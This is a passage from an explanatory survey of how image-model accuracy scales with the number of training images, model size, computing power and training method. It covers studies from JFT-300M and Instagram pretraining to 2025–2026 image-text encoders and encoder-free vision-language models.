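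The team trained on every subset for four epochs, so computation grew with the number of images. Other results in the study suggest the computation mattered a good deal. With all 300 million images, the score was 35.0 after 1.3 epochs, 36.1 after 2.6 and 36.8 after four. Most of that rise came from showing the model the same images again.

Pretraining on ImageNet scored 34.5 on the same 8,000 images, 2.6 points more than pretraining on 30 million JFT images. The two runs processed fairly similar numbers of images, counting repeats, about 190 million for ImageNet over 150 epochs and 120 million for the JFT subset. At that scale, the hand-checked set was still better than a web set more than 20 times its size. Pretraining on the full set of 300 million JFT images was already slightly ahead of ImageNet after 1.3 epochs, or about 390 million images.

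Deeper networks gained more from the larger dataset. With 50 layers, the score rose from 31.6 with ImageNet pretraining to 33.5 with JFT-300M. With 152 layers, it rose from 34.7 to 37.7. Going from 101 layers to 152 added 0.9 points with JFT-300M but only 0.2 with ImageNet, so extra depth had nearly stopped helping networks pretrained on the hand-labeled set.

The number of categories hardly mattered. Sun and colleagues compared 30 million JFT images whose labels corresponded to ImageNet's classes with 30 million that covered all 18,291 categories, and the scores were 31.2 and 31.9 respectively.

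JFT-300M contained near-copies of 5,536 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and 1,648 of the 8,000 COCO test images. Removing these images from the tests changed ImageNet accuracy only from 79.2% to 79.3% and the COCO score from 36.8 to 36.7.

Gupta, one of the four researchers, thinks all these figures are underestimates because the team used training settings developed for a million images and lacked the resources to search for better ones.

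### A plateau on Flickr

An earlier study, *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data* (Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2015), trained networks on 99 million Flickr photographs to predict words from the titles, captions and hashtags. Performance kept improving well beyond one million images, the size of ImageNet, but levelled out after about 50 million. Sun and colleagues describe this as a plateau in detection at 100 million images, which is not quite right, because the curve that levelled out measured word prediction and the transfer tests were classification.

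Sun and colleagues give two explanations: Flickr photographs are less varied and have noisier labels than images from the whole web, and, more importantly in their view, the networks were too small to benefit. Joulin and colleagues also suspected that the networks were too small, and their results are consistent with this. They used AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and GoogLeNet, which is deeper but narrower. On Pascal VOC, AlexNet scored higher with Flickr pretraining than with ImageNet pretraining (62.4 against 59.8), while GoogLeNet, which they thought had less capacity, scored lower (73.2 against 77.1).

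Neither study trained the same network on both Flickr and JFT images, so the two explanations can't be separated. Sun and colleagues' depth comparison is the best evidence that the networks caused the 2015 plateau. If they did, the plateau counts against the sufficiency claim, that more images are enough by themselves, but not against the average claim.

### Mahajan and colleagues: 3.5 billion images

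The Instagram study could test the explanation further because its networks had up to 829 million weights. Mahajan and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen features from networks of three sizes, pretrained on 3.5 million to 3.5 billion images. Accuracy again rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the pretraining set grew by a fixed factor, and larger networks gained more. The gains shrank between one billion and 3.5 billion images, even on tests with 5,000 and 9,000 classes, where accuracy was far below its maximum. Here too, the total number of images processed in training grew with the size of the set.

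The best result was 85.4% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, against 79.8% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone. It came from training on 940 million images with the roughly 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's classes, the only image set the team used for its largest networks. With one mid-sized network and a linear probe, these images gave 83.3%, while 3.5 billion images with a broader set of 17,000 hashtags gave 83.6%, a gain of 0.3 points from nearly four times as many images.

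On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, the order reversed, and networks trained on 17,000 hashtags beat those trained on 1,500 by about seven points. Sun and colleagues had found that the choice of categories hardly mattered, but they checked this only on COCO, which covers 80 kinds of everyday objects. Training labels need to cover more when the test covers a wider range of things.

Mahajan and colleagues also deliberately replaced some of the hashtags in a set of a billion images with random ones. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. These errors were in addition to any the users had already made.

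The gains were smaller for object detection. The best COCO score rose from 43.7 to 45.2, and most of the improvement came from naming objects rather than placing boxes. For locating body joints, pretraining on a billion Instagram images scored lower than pretraining on ImageNet, 65.3 against 67.0. The lack of position information in hashtags can't fully explain this, because JFT's labels lack it too, and Sun and colleagues saw body-joint scores rise after pretraining on JFT.

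Training on hashtags remained competitive for some years. A larger successor, described in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), used a fairly simple method and performed on par with the best systems of its time on a range of tasks. The paper warns that such training may pass on or amplify harmful associations in the hashtags.

### Image-text encoders in 2025 and 2026

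Most of the leading general-purpose image networks now learn from text. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) lists many successors that kept CLIP's pair of networks and changed the data, the loss or the architecture. For *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained on 10 billion images with 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages. Their loss treats whether each image matches each text as a separate yes-or-no question, so the batch of three above would give nine questions, three of them with the answer yes. They also trained the network to write captions and, in the last fifth of training, added training on the images without their text. *TIPSv2* (2026) similarly adds two self-supervised losses to the contrastive one.

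Meta's Perception Encoder uses contrastive training alone. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Perception Encoder* that the network can still learn from a repeated pair, because the wrong texts in the batch are different each time. While developing their method, they therefore went through a set of 2.3 billion pairs about ten times, showing the network 24 billion images in total. They also found that the middle layers of the finished network contained good features for locating objects. After further tuning to bring these out, a detector built on the network scored 66.0 on COCO.

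In *Xray-Visual Models*, Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a network, also from Meta, on two kinds of web label. It learns first from images and videos without labels, then from hashtags, and finally from image-text pairs. They report over 15 billion image-text pairs in one part of the paper and about 10 billion in another.

| Encoder | Training data | Weights | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
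| SigLIP 2 (February 2025) | 10 billion images, 12 billion texts | 1 billion | 85.0% zero-shot on ImageNet |
| Perception Encoder (April 2025) | 2.3 billion pairs in development, plus 22 million videos | 2 billion | 86.6% on average over six zero-shot tests |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | 10 to 15 billion image-text pairs, 10 billion videos with hashtags | 2 billion | 89.3% top-1 on ImageNet |

The scores are not directly comparable. The Perception Encoder's score is an average over ImageNet and five variants of it, and ImageNet accuracy depends heavily on the kind of test. For example, one of Xray-Visual's smaller networks scored 87.4% with a linear classifier and 80.0% zero-shot.

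Among networks with about 300 million weights, CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, scored 75.5% zero-shot on ImageNet, and SigLIP 2, trained on 25 times as many images, scored 82.5%. But OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP trained on billions of pairs, scored only 74.0%, so the number of pairs can't fully explain SigLIP 2's higher score.

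## The shape of the curve: how accuracy changes with the number of images

In the Google and Facebook experiments of 2017 and 2018, scores rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the pretraining set grew by a fixed factor. That pattern must eventually end, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Several formulas fit the existing measurements about equally well but give very different results for larger datasets, so a forecast depends heavily on the choice of formula.

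### The candidate formulas

In these formulas, x is the amount of training.

| Curve | Formula | Effect of a tenfold increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | error = p − q · log₁₀(x) | The error falls by q points |
| Power law | error = a · x^(−c) | The error shrinks to 10^(−c) of its size |
| Power law with a ceiling | error = a · x^(−c) + e | The part of the error above e shrinks to 10^(−c) of its size |

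The exponent c sets how fast the error falls. With an exponent of 0.3, a tenfold increase in x halves the error, because 10^(−0.3) is 0.50. With an exponent of 0.1, the same increase removes only about a fifth of the error. The constant e is the error that remains however large x gets, so it limits the accuracy that more images can achieve. The logarithmic curve can hold only over a limited range of x, because it eventually gives an error below zero.

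Zhai and colleagues used a fuller version, the double-saturating power law, to describe the best results they got at each computing budget:

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

Their letters differ from those in the table. E is the error, C is the computing spent on training, and the four constants have these meanings:

- a sets the height of the curve. Doubling it doubles the part of the error above the floor at every budget.
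- b is the exponent, so it sets how fast the error falls.
- c is the floor. The largest networks did not tend towards zero error, and Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that even a network of unlimited capacity would make some mistakes on ImageNet.
- d corrects the formula for very small budgets. An untrained network still gets some images right by guessing, about one in 1,000 on ImageNet. Without d, the formula would give an error that grows without limit as C approaches zero. Once C is much larger than d, the correction stops mattering.

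### What x counts

Researchers have plotted error against the number of unique images, the number of images seen in training (counting repeats), and the amount of computing. The choice matters because these rarely grow at the same rate. When Wang and colleagues fixed the number of images seen at 100 billion, one network's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 70.4% with one billion unique images and 75.1% with 100 billion.

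Plotting error against computing mixes the most factors. The best result at a large computing budget usually comes from a larger network, so the curve shows the combined effect of growing the network and the data. A forecaster who treats ten times the computing as ten times the images is assuming the sufficiency claim.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has an error of 30% after training on one billion images, and the true curve is a power law with a floor of 20% and an exponent of 0.3. The error above the floor is then 10 points, and each tenfold increase in images halves it, to 5.0, 2.5 and then 1.3 points.

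Suppose a forecaster knows only that the error is 30% at one billion images and 25% at ten billion. A logarithmic curve through these points falls by five percentage points with each tenfold increase in images. A power law without a floor multiplies the error by 25/30 with each tenfold increase, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.08.

| Images | True curve, with floor | Logarithmic | Power law without floor |
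|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 billion | 25.0% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 billion | 22.5% | 20% | 20.8% |
| 1 trillion | 21.3% | 15% | 17.4% |

The gap is even wider for the number of images needed to reach a target error. Reaching 21% takes about 63 billion images on the logarithmic curve, about 90 billion on the power law without a floor, and about 2.2 trillion on the true curve. The true curve never falls to 19%, no matter how many images are added.

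More measurements between one and ten billion images would hardly help tell the curves apart. At 3.2 billion, the logarithmic curve gives 27.5%, the plain power law 27.4% and the true curve 27.1%. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, saw accuracy shift by 0.2 to 0.5 points when they changed only the batch size, so a difference of 0.4 points could easily come from a detail of the training.

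A run on 100 million images would help more. The true curve gives an error of 40% there, and three results of 40%, 30% and 25% clearly rule out the other two curves, but they still don't determine the floor precisely. If the last result were half a point lower, at 24.5%, the fitted floor would be 17.8% and the exponent 0.26. If it were half a point higher, the floor would be 21.8% and the exponent 0.35. A higher fitted floor goes with a larger exponent, so a larger exponent doesn't necessarily mean there is more to gain from adding images.

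### Why each new image helps less

Power laws appear so often in these measurements that theorists have looked for a reason. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, treat photographs as points in a space where similar ones are close together. A network's predictions for a new photograph rely on what it learned from nearby training images, and they are more accurate the closer those images are. Early training images fall in empty regions, but later ones fall mostly between earlier ones, so each covers less new space.

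The gaps close more slowly when images vary in more independent ways, such as pose, lighting and background. Suppose there are d of these ways (unrelated to the d in the formula above). Halving the gaps between points on a line takes twice as many points. On a square it takes four times as many, and with d directions it takes 2^d times as many. The typical distance from a new photograph to its nearest training image therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of images raised to the power −1/d. If the loss depends smoothly on that distance, the loss also follows a power law.

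Bahri and colleagues expect an exponent of about 4/d or more when the network fills the gaps between training images accurately with nearly straight lines. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, had already derived 4/d as the exponent for the number of weights in a network. With twelve directions (d = 12), 4/d is one third. At that exponent, halving the gaps would take 4,096 times as many images and reduce the loss to a sixteenth.

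The prediction held when Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network on artificial data, where they could set d, but the relationship was less clear on standard image collections. They found that merging classes into broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while using a different set of images or adding noise to the images changed it a great deal. An exponent measured on one collection may therefore not apply to another, even if both come from the web.

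The argument also does not allow for an error floor. It assumes that the network classifies every training image correctly, that the labels are correct, and that the test images come from the same source as the training images. None of these assumptions holds for a network that is trained on web images where one in five labels is wrong and then tested on ImageNet.

### Measured exponents, 2017 to 2025

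The first broad set of measurements came from Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments on translation, language, speech and images that used about 50 years of graphics-processor time. For images, the team trained networks on between one and 800 ImageNet photographs per class, so x here is the number of unique, hand-checked images. At each dataset size, they tried networks with between 89,000 and 121 million weights and kept the best.

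Below about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, top-1 error followed a power law with an exponent of 0.309, so ten times as many images cut it to 49% of its previous value. For the same networks and images, top-5 error fell faster, with an exponent of 0.488, so the same increase cut it to 33%.

These exponents reflect larger networks as well as more data, since the best network grew by a factor of about 3.7 for each tenfold increase in images. The effect of keeping the network fixed was clearest in speech recognition, where a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. An error floor can therefore come from the particular network rather than the task. Hestness and colleagues expected the task to have a floor too, partly because of mislabelled images, but did not reach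 one on any real application.

The ImageNet exponent describes how error falls with more images of the same kind, labelled for the same test. The ResNet-101 that Google trained in 2017 had an error of 22.5% after training on ImageNet alone. With an exponent of 0.309, 234 times as many images would reduce that to about 4%. Pretraining on JFT-300M, which is about 234 times the size of ImageNet, reduced it only to 20.8%.

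Hestness and colleagues thought it curious that the Google team had described its curve as logarithmic. For detection, a logarithmic curve and a power law are almost the same. The COCO scores for 30 and 300 million pretraining images were 31.9 and 36.8. Extending them to three billion images gives 41.7 on a logarithmic curve and 41.3 on a power law that takes 100 minus the score as the error. When the error is large and falls slowly, a power law is nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of images.

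Cherti and colleagues fitted plain power laws to the results of image-text training. They trained CLIP networks of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images with their texts. The networks saw up to 34 billion images in training, counting repeats. In these power laws, x is the amount of computation used in training, and the fit includes only the best network in each range of computation. For comparison, they fitted the same formula to OpenAI's original CLIP networks, which have the same design.

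| Zero-shot test | Exponent, networks trained on LAION | Exponent, OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the class, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Naming the class, altered versions of ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Finding the image for a text, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Finding the image for a text, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 |

OpenAI's networks improved faster at classifying images, and the LAION networks improved faster at finding them. Cherti and colleagues attribute this to the training sets, because the other main difference was batch size, and changing it had little effect. The CLIP exponents are based on only three networks, so their exact values are not very reliable, though a later study with many more runs ranked them in the same order.

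Their experiments also show two ways a curve can flatten early. Smaller networks did no better, and sometimes worse, with two billion pairs than with 400 million until the number of images seen in training, counting repeats, rose to 34 billion. A large network gained almost nothing from more passes through the 400 million pairs, but it did gain from longer training on two billion. Someone who looked at only one of these sets of runs might have concluded that more data, or more training, no longer helped.

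The most careful public fits are in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included several people from the earlier LAION study. They trained networks in 15 configurations and at 11 training lengths, from 1.28 million to three billion images seen, mainly on DataComp, a public set of 1.4 billion image-text pairs. No run repeated the set more than about twice, which kept the effect of repetition small. They tested both CLIP and MaMMUT, which adds caption writing to contrastive training.

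They used the double-saturating formula, with computing as x, and got the following results for zero-shot classification on ImageNet:

| Method | Exponent | Floor under the error |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.227 | 11.1% |
| MaMMUT | 0.233 | 7.6% |

The 2025 exponent of 0.227 is about twice the 2022 exponent of 0.11, but the two are not directly comparable because the 2025 exponent applies only to the part of the error above the floor. At the computing budget of a large CLIP network that processes three billion images in training, the 2025 formula gives an error of 23.8%. With ten times the computing, it gives 18.6%, while a plain power law with an exponent of 0.11, starting from the same error, gives 18.5%. With a hundred times the computing, the 2025 formula gives 15.6% and the power law 14.3%. The choice between the formulas matters only far beyond the measurements.

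### Judging a curve by its forecasts

If several curves fit the same points, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) proposed testing a curve more strictly by fitting it only to the smaller runs, then checking how well it predicts the larger ones.

Their main example is a mid-sized network pretrained on subsets of JFT-300M and scored on 10-shot ImageNet error, with x as the number of images seen. They fitted power laws with a ceiling to the results up to 500 million images. Exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 gave largely overlapping curves, and 0.24 fitted best. But an exponent of 0.40 best predicted the error for the runs between one and two billion images. Most earlier studies reported the best-fitting exponent, which would have been the wrong one here.

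Part of the trouble comes from small runs, where networks are still close to guessing and no power law applies yet. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore proposed a formula that bends smoothly from guessing into a power law:

(error − e) ÷ (g − error)^k = a · x^(−c)

Here g is the error of a random guess, and k controls how long the curve stays near g. When k is zero, the formula is the power law with a ceiling. In a test on an artificial problem with 20% of the labels flipped, so that the lowest possible error was exactly 20%, the ordinary power law with a ceiling was accurate only when all the small runs were excluded. The new formula was accurate with or without them. On 72 image classification tests, it predicted better than three older formulas in more than 70% of cases. However, these predictions went no further than twice the largest x used in the fit, and forecasts about the web's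 remaining images need to go much further.

They also found larger exponents for larger networks of the same design. Hestness and colleagues had found that better designs lowered the whole curve but did not change its slope. The studies measured different things, since Hestness and colleagues picked the best network size for each amount of data. Still, the newer result is a reason not to assume that a small network's exponent applies to a large one.

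Flexible formulas can do better still. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) smoothly joins several power laws so that the slope can change along the curve. On the same kind of image tests, this formula gave the best predictions in 69% of cases, compared with 14% for the next best formula. But forecasters can't use it to predict where the slope will next change if their measurements stop before that point.

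Nezhurina and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own fits, to see whether a floor improves the predictions. They fitted the curves up to a certain budget and predicted the accuracy of networks trained with up to nearly six times as much:

| Largest network of each method | Measured accuracy | Predicted, with floor | Predicted, without floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.4% | 77.3% | 80.6% |
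| MaMMUT | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.5% |

Leaving out the floor made the predictions one to three points too optimistic for every network the team held back. This is good evidence that progress slows down more than a plain power law implies, but much weaker evidence for the value of the floor. With the floor included, the CLIP predictions were slightly too pessimistic. When the team repeated the fit on runs with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights, which researchers normally reduce towards the end), the floor for MaMMUT came out at 19.8% instead of 7.6%. Its best MaMMUT network, trained in the normal way, has an error of 19.7%, already just below that floor.

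That network also tests the value of repeated images, because it saw 12.8 billion images by going through the 1.4 billion pairs about nine times. The formula, fitted to runs with little repetition, predicted 82.0% accuracy, but the network reached 80.3%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found that repeated images worked as well as new ones until a network began to overfit, doing worse on new images as training went on. Nine passes seem to be too many for that to hold, at least for image-text training, so a curve that plots accuracy against images seen overstates the gains once the supply of new images runs out.

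Small errors in predicted accuracy lead to large errors in the estimated number of images needed. In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) fitted four types of curve to the accuracy of networks trained on up to 600,000 ImageNet images. The curves predicted accuracy at 900,000 images to within one to six points. But reaching 67% accuracy took 900,000 images, and the curves' estimates of that number were off by 120,000 to 310,000. Curves fitted to only 125,000 images had much larger errors. Each type of curve was almost always too optimistic or almost always too pessimistic, so using several together gives a rough range for the true requirement.

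Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, also recommend predicting a range. They trained a network on artificial curves, including some that rise for a while before falling again, to predict a spread of possible continuations instead of a single line. In one of their examples, a curve that has gone flat may have reached its floor or may still drop steeply later, and the measurements so far can look the same in both cases.

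## Model size, computing power and training method

The plateau that Joulin and colleagues saw on Flickr could have come from the images or from networks too small to use them. Researchers have to vary network size and the number of images separately to tell such causes apart.

### Detectors that could not use more examples

In *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues did this for the object detectors that were standard before neural networks replaced them. Such a detector described each region of a photograph by the directions of its edges, then compared the description with a set of templates, for example a bicycle from the side and a bicycle from the front. The score of a region x was that of its best template:

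S(x) = maxₘ [ wₘ · φ(x) + bₘ ]

Here φ(x) is the description of the edges, wₘ is template m, and bₘ is a constant that favours some templates over others. Adding templates makes the model larger, so the team could vary model size and the number of examples independently.

The standard collection, PASCAL, had 6,167 examples of the 11 kinds of object they studied. They gathered 81,075 from Flickr, closely following PASCAL's procedure. In a blind comparison of horse images from the two collections, a viewer preferred the new ones 51% of the time, so the new images were about as good as the old.

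At first, some detectors got worse with more examples. One cause was a setting that limits how large the numbers in a template can grow, which has to be chosen again for each training set size. Another was the automatic grouping of examples, which sometimes mixed different viewpoints in one template. Even after the team dealt with both problems, performance levelled off at about ten templates with about 100 examples each, or roughly 1,000 examples of an object. The new collection had between 4,900 and 14,000 examples of each object.

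Zhu and colleagues kept the same description of edges but built templates from parts, such as a wheel, that many templates could share. The program could then combine parts in ways that did not occur in the training images, and it did significantly better, so the description of edges was not the problem. But the part-based models also levelled off, and the team expected the greatest gains to come from better representations and from learning methods that could use large collections efficiently.

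Neural networks soon provided both. They have the same kind of limit, but at a much larger scale. This is why Sun and colleagues saw deeper networks gain more from the same 300 million images.

### Vision Transformers from 5 million to 2 billion weights

Zhai and colleagues measured this limit in 2021. They used Vision Transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and update each list over many layers using all the others. In a name such as L/16, L (large) is the size of the network and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. The smallest network, Ti/16, had about 5 million weights, L/16 had about 300 million, and the largest, G/14, had nearly 2 billion.

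The training sets ranged from one million images to the three billion in JFT-3B, Google's successor to JFT-300M. The team trained most combinations of network and training set for several lengths of time, using anything from less than a day on one core of a Google TPU chip to more than 10,000 core-days.

The small network Ti/16 gained nothing from more images, but the larger L/16 needed them. With 30 million images, L/16's 10-shot error on ImageNet never fell below 27%, however long it trained. On larger sets it reached 19%. For the largest networks, even 300 million images were too few.

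Too few weights, too few images or too little computing power can each limit a network's performance, and adding more of one helps little while another is in short supply. The claim that more images are enough to improve performance therefore fails for Ti/16, but it holds up to at least three billion images for the largest networks, which still improved when the training set grew from one billion to three billion.

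Some of the gain from a larger collection does not come from its size. Zhai and colleagues replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B without training for longer, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about one point for small and large networks alike. The networks trained on JFT-3B were already ahead before the others had finished their first pass through JFT-300M. Neither group had repeated an image yet, so both had seen the same number of unique images. The difference must come from which images the collections contain or from their labels, which cover more categories in JFT-3B.

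Larger networks also learned more from each image. Among networks pretrained on three billion images, Ti/16 had to process nearly 100 times as many images as L/16 to reach the same 10-shot error, and about 20 times as many to match its error after fine-tuning. L/16 uses more computation per image, so the difference in total computation is smaller. Still, when enough images are available, Zhai and colleagues recommend training a larger network for fewer steps.

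The training method also mattered. Researchers usually penalise large weights equally throughout the network during training. A much stronger penalty on the final layer alone made a network worse at the pretraining task but much better at learning from a few examples. With this change, G/14's 10-shot accuracy was more than five points above that of the best earlier Vision Transformer.

After fine-tuning, G/14 scored 90.45% on ImageNet, a record at the time but only slightly above the previous best of 90.2%. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, it scored 70.5%, while CLIP scored 72.3% after training on less than a seventh as many images. Zhai and colleagues think CLIP benefited from not being fine-tuned on ImageNet.

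### New images against repeated ones

In a 2026 experiment with Meta's Xray-Visual networks, Mishra and colleagues separated the effect of new images from that of longer training. They trained a network with 2 billion weights on sets of one billion to five billion unique examples and stopped every run after 500,000 steps. The runs with smaller sets repeated images to reach 500,000 steps.

Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose consistently as the training set grew from one billion examples to five billion. The network and the number of training steps stayed the same, so the gain came from the data alone. It also shows that a new image helps more than a repeated one, at least for a network of this size. But this is one test of one kind of network. The method also included an extra loss, which Mishra and colleagues added partly to help the network benefit from more examples. This loss trains the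 network to produce output that can be recovered after it is shrunk to a tenth of its length and random noise is added. In a separate comparison, the loss raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 79.09% to 79.39%.

Network size made a much bigger difference in the same project. At the same image resolution, a size B network scored 72.2% zero-shot on ImageNet, while a larger size H network, which also used slightly smaller patches, scored 79.1%. The larger network was much slower, processing 30 images a second on one graphics processor, compared with 227 for the smaller one.

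### How much of the progress came from better methods

Comparisons within one study show what each factor can do, but not how much each contributed to the field's progress. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated this from 124 models tested on ImageNet since 2012. They fitted a formula in which accuracy is the product of two terms, one for computing and one for images:

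accuracy = s(C) × s(D), where s(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computing)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Computing and images are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used in 2012. The year stands in for better methods, since a newer model with the same computing and images should do better only because researchers have learned to use them more effectively. Because s(C) and s(D) are both below one, a shortage of either computing or images limits accuracy.

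Putting different values into the formula shows how unequal the factors are:

| Change from AlexNet in 2012 | Accuracy given by the formula |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Ten times the images | 61.9% |
| Ten times the computing | 66.4% |
| Ten times both | 67.8% |
| Methods of 2019, same images and computing | 76.8% |

Under the formula, the 2012 model would reach only 71% even with unlimited images. That limit comes partly from the formula's form, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against using the formula far outside the range of their data.

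The gain from adding images depends on whether computing has already grown. To divide the progress from one actual model to another among images, computing and methods, they therefore averaged each factor's contribution over all six orders in which the three could change. This average is called a Shapley value. In the table below, ResNeXt-101 is a later network trained on ImageNet alone, and ViT-H/14 is a Vision Transformer trained on JFT-300M.

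| Comparison | Better methods | More computing | More images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

From AlexNet to ViT-H/14, the error fell by 24.8 points, and about three of those points came from having more than 200 times as many images. Images accounted for at most 28% of the improvement in any of the comparisons. They mattered more in later comparisons, after the easier gains from methods and computing had been made.

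Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of four to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown (2020) had estimated slower progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, where they calculated that the computing needed to match AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, which is a halving every 16 months. Hardware efficiency improved by a factor of 11 over the same period. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the halving time depends heavily on the target accuracy. In their model, it is nearly eight months for 60% accuracy but under one month for 88%, because early methods would need an enormous amount of computing to reach 88%.

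The shares are rough estimates. The year term includes anything that improved steadily over time, so gains from better-chosen training images would appear as gains from better methods. The effect of the number of images is also hard to estimate precisely from 124 models. Without an assumption that ruled out extreme values, about 5% of the simulated samples gave unrealistic estimates of this effect.

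According to the estimates, methods that saved computing explained 4 to 11 times as much of the progress in this period as methods that helped models do more with the same images. More recent work gives some reason to think that better methods can make up for missing images, although these estimates might suggest otherwise.

### A tenth of the images with a different method

The company Robbyant trained its LingBot-Vision model on 161 million unlabeled images selected from two billion (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*). Meta trained DINOv3, one of the strongest networks trained without labels, on ten times as many images.

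In both methods, a network receives an image with some patches hidden and learns to match the output that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the full image. Usually the program hides patches at random. Fu and colleagues also hide every patch that contains a boundary between objects or surfaces, and train the network to predict where the boundary runs. The copy finds the boundaries, so people do not have to draw them.

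The team first tested this idea on ImageNet's training images, using the same training configuration for each version. Adding the boundary task and hiding the boundary patches reduced the error in estimating depth from 0.474 to 0.443 and raised a measure of ImageNet accuracy from 81.6% to 82.0%. Hiding the patches without adding the task was no better than the standard method, so the gain came from the task.

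The table compares the full-scale network with DINOv3 and its predecessor, DINOv2. All tests are linear probes. Lower depth scores are better.

| | LingBot-Vision | DINOv3 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 billion | 7 billion | about 1 billion |
| Unique training images | 161 million | 1,689 million | 142 million |
| Depth error, indoor scenes (NYUv2) | 0.296 | 0.309 | 0.372 |
| Depth error, street scenes (KITTI) | 2.552 | 2.346 | 2.624 |
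| Labelling each region, varied scenes (ADE20K) | 53.5 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Labelling each region, Pascal VOC | 87.5 | 86.6 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet linear probe | 86.3% | 87.9% | 87.0% |

LingBot-Vision performs better than DINOv3 on indoor depth and Pascal VOC but worse on the other three tests. Its training set had a tenth as many images. Training made nearly ten passes through that set, compared with fewer than three for DINOv3, so LingBot-Vision trained on about 1.5 billion images counting repeats, and DINOv3 on about 4.6 billion.

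DINOv2 is the fairer comparison for judging the method, because it is close to LingBot-Vision in size and number of training images. LingBot-Vision is clearly better than DINOv2 at depth and at labelling regions, though slightly worse on ImageNet. More images can't explain the improvement, but the boundary task isn't the only cause, since Fu and colleagues also borrowed later training stages from DINOv3 and chose their images differently. Better methods made up for most or all of a tenfold difference in images on tasks that depend on the layout of a scene, but not on naming what is in the picture.

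### Language models that read image patches directly

Many language models that answer questions about pictures use a separate vision network, called the encoder, which other researchers have often pretrained on billions of web images. The encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, which the language network processes along with the text. Some recent models have no encoder. They cut the image into patches, convert each patch with a simple calculation, and rely on the language network to learn the rest of the visual processing. If these models perform as well as those with encoders, a separate pretraining run on billions of images is unnecessary, although they still need images to learn from.

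In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), Ge, Li and Qiu measured how much small models of this kind use an image. Each model predicted a text three times: with the real image, with its patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image of the same size. If a model predicts just as well with the grey image, it has learned language rather than vision. On documents, the text-prediction loss of a model without an encoder fell from 2.35 to 1.52 during training. Replacing the real image with the grey one never raised the loss by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from language.

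A pretrained encoder made a large difference at this scale. When the answer contained digits from a document, giving the model the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with Google's SigLIP 2 encoder, but by only two to three points without an encoder. The same encoder with random starting weights didn't help either, though Ge and colleagues trained it for only a fifth as long as their longest runs.

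Much larger public models without encoders, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, do use the layout of the image. On documents, the same measure of layout use is 0.53 to 0.76 for these models, 0.65 to 0.82 for recent models with encoders, and at most 0.07 for the small models. The benefit of the encoder seems to shrink with more training.

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much computing power models without a visual encoder would need to match those with one. It compares language networks of 11 sizes, trained with and without an encoder. On text about images, the models without one had a higher loss at every budget tested, but their loss fell faster as the budget grew. Extending the two curves puts the crossing point at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, with an 80% interval from 4.2 × 10²¹ to 1.0 × 10²². That is six times the largest budget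 used in the fit, but roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model needs for pretraining.

Models without an encoder should catch up with models that have one soonest on science and mathematics problems, where the image is often a simple diagram, and much later on captions and on reading text in images. Their loss also includes the language learning that Ge and colleagues separated out, so models with equal loss may not be equally good at vision.

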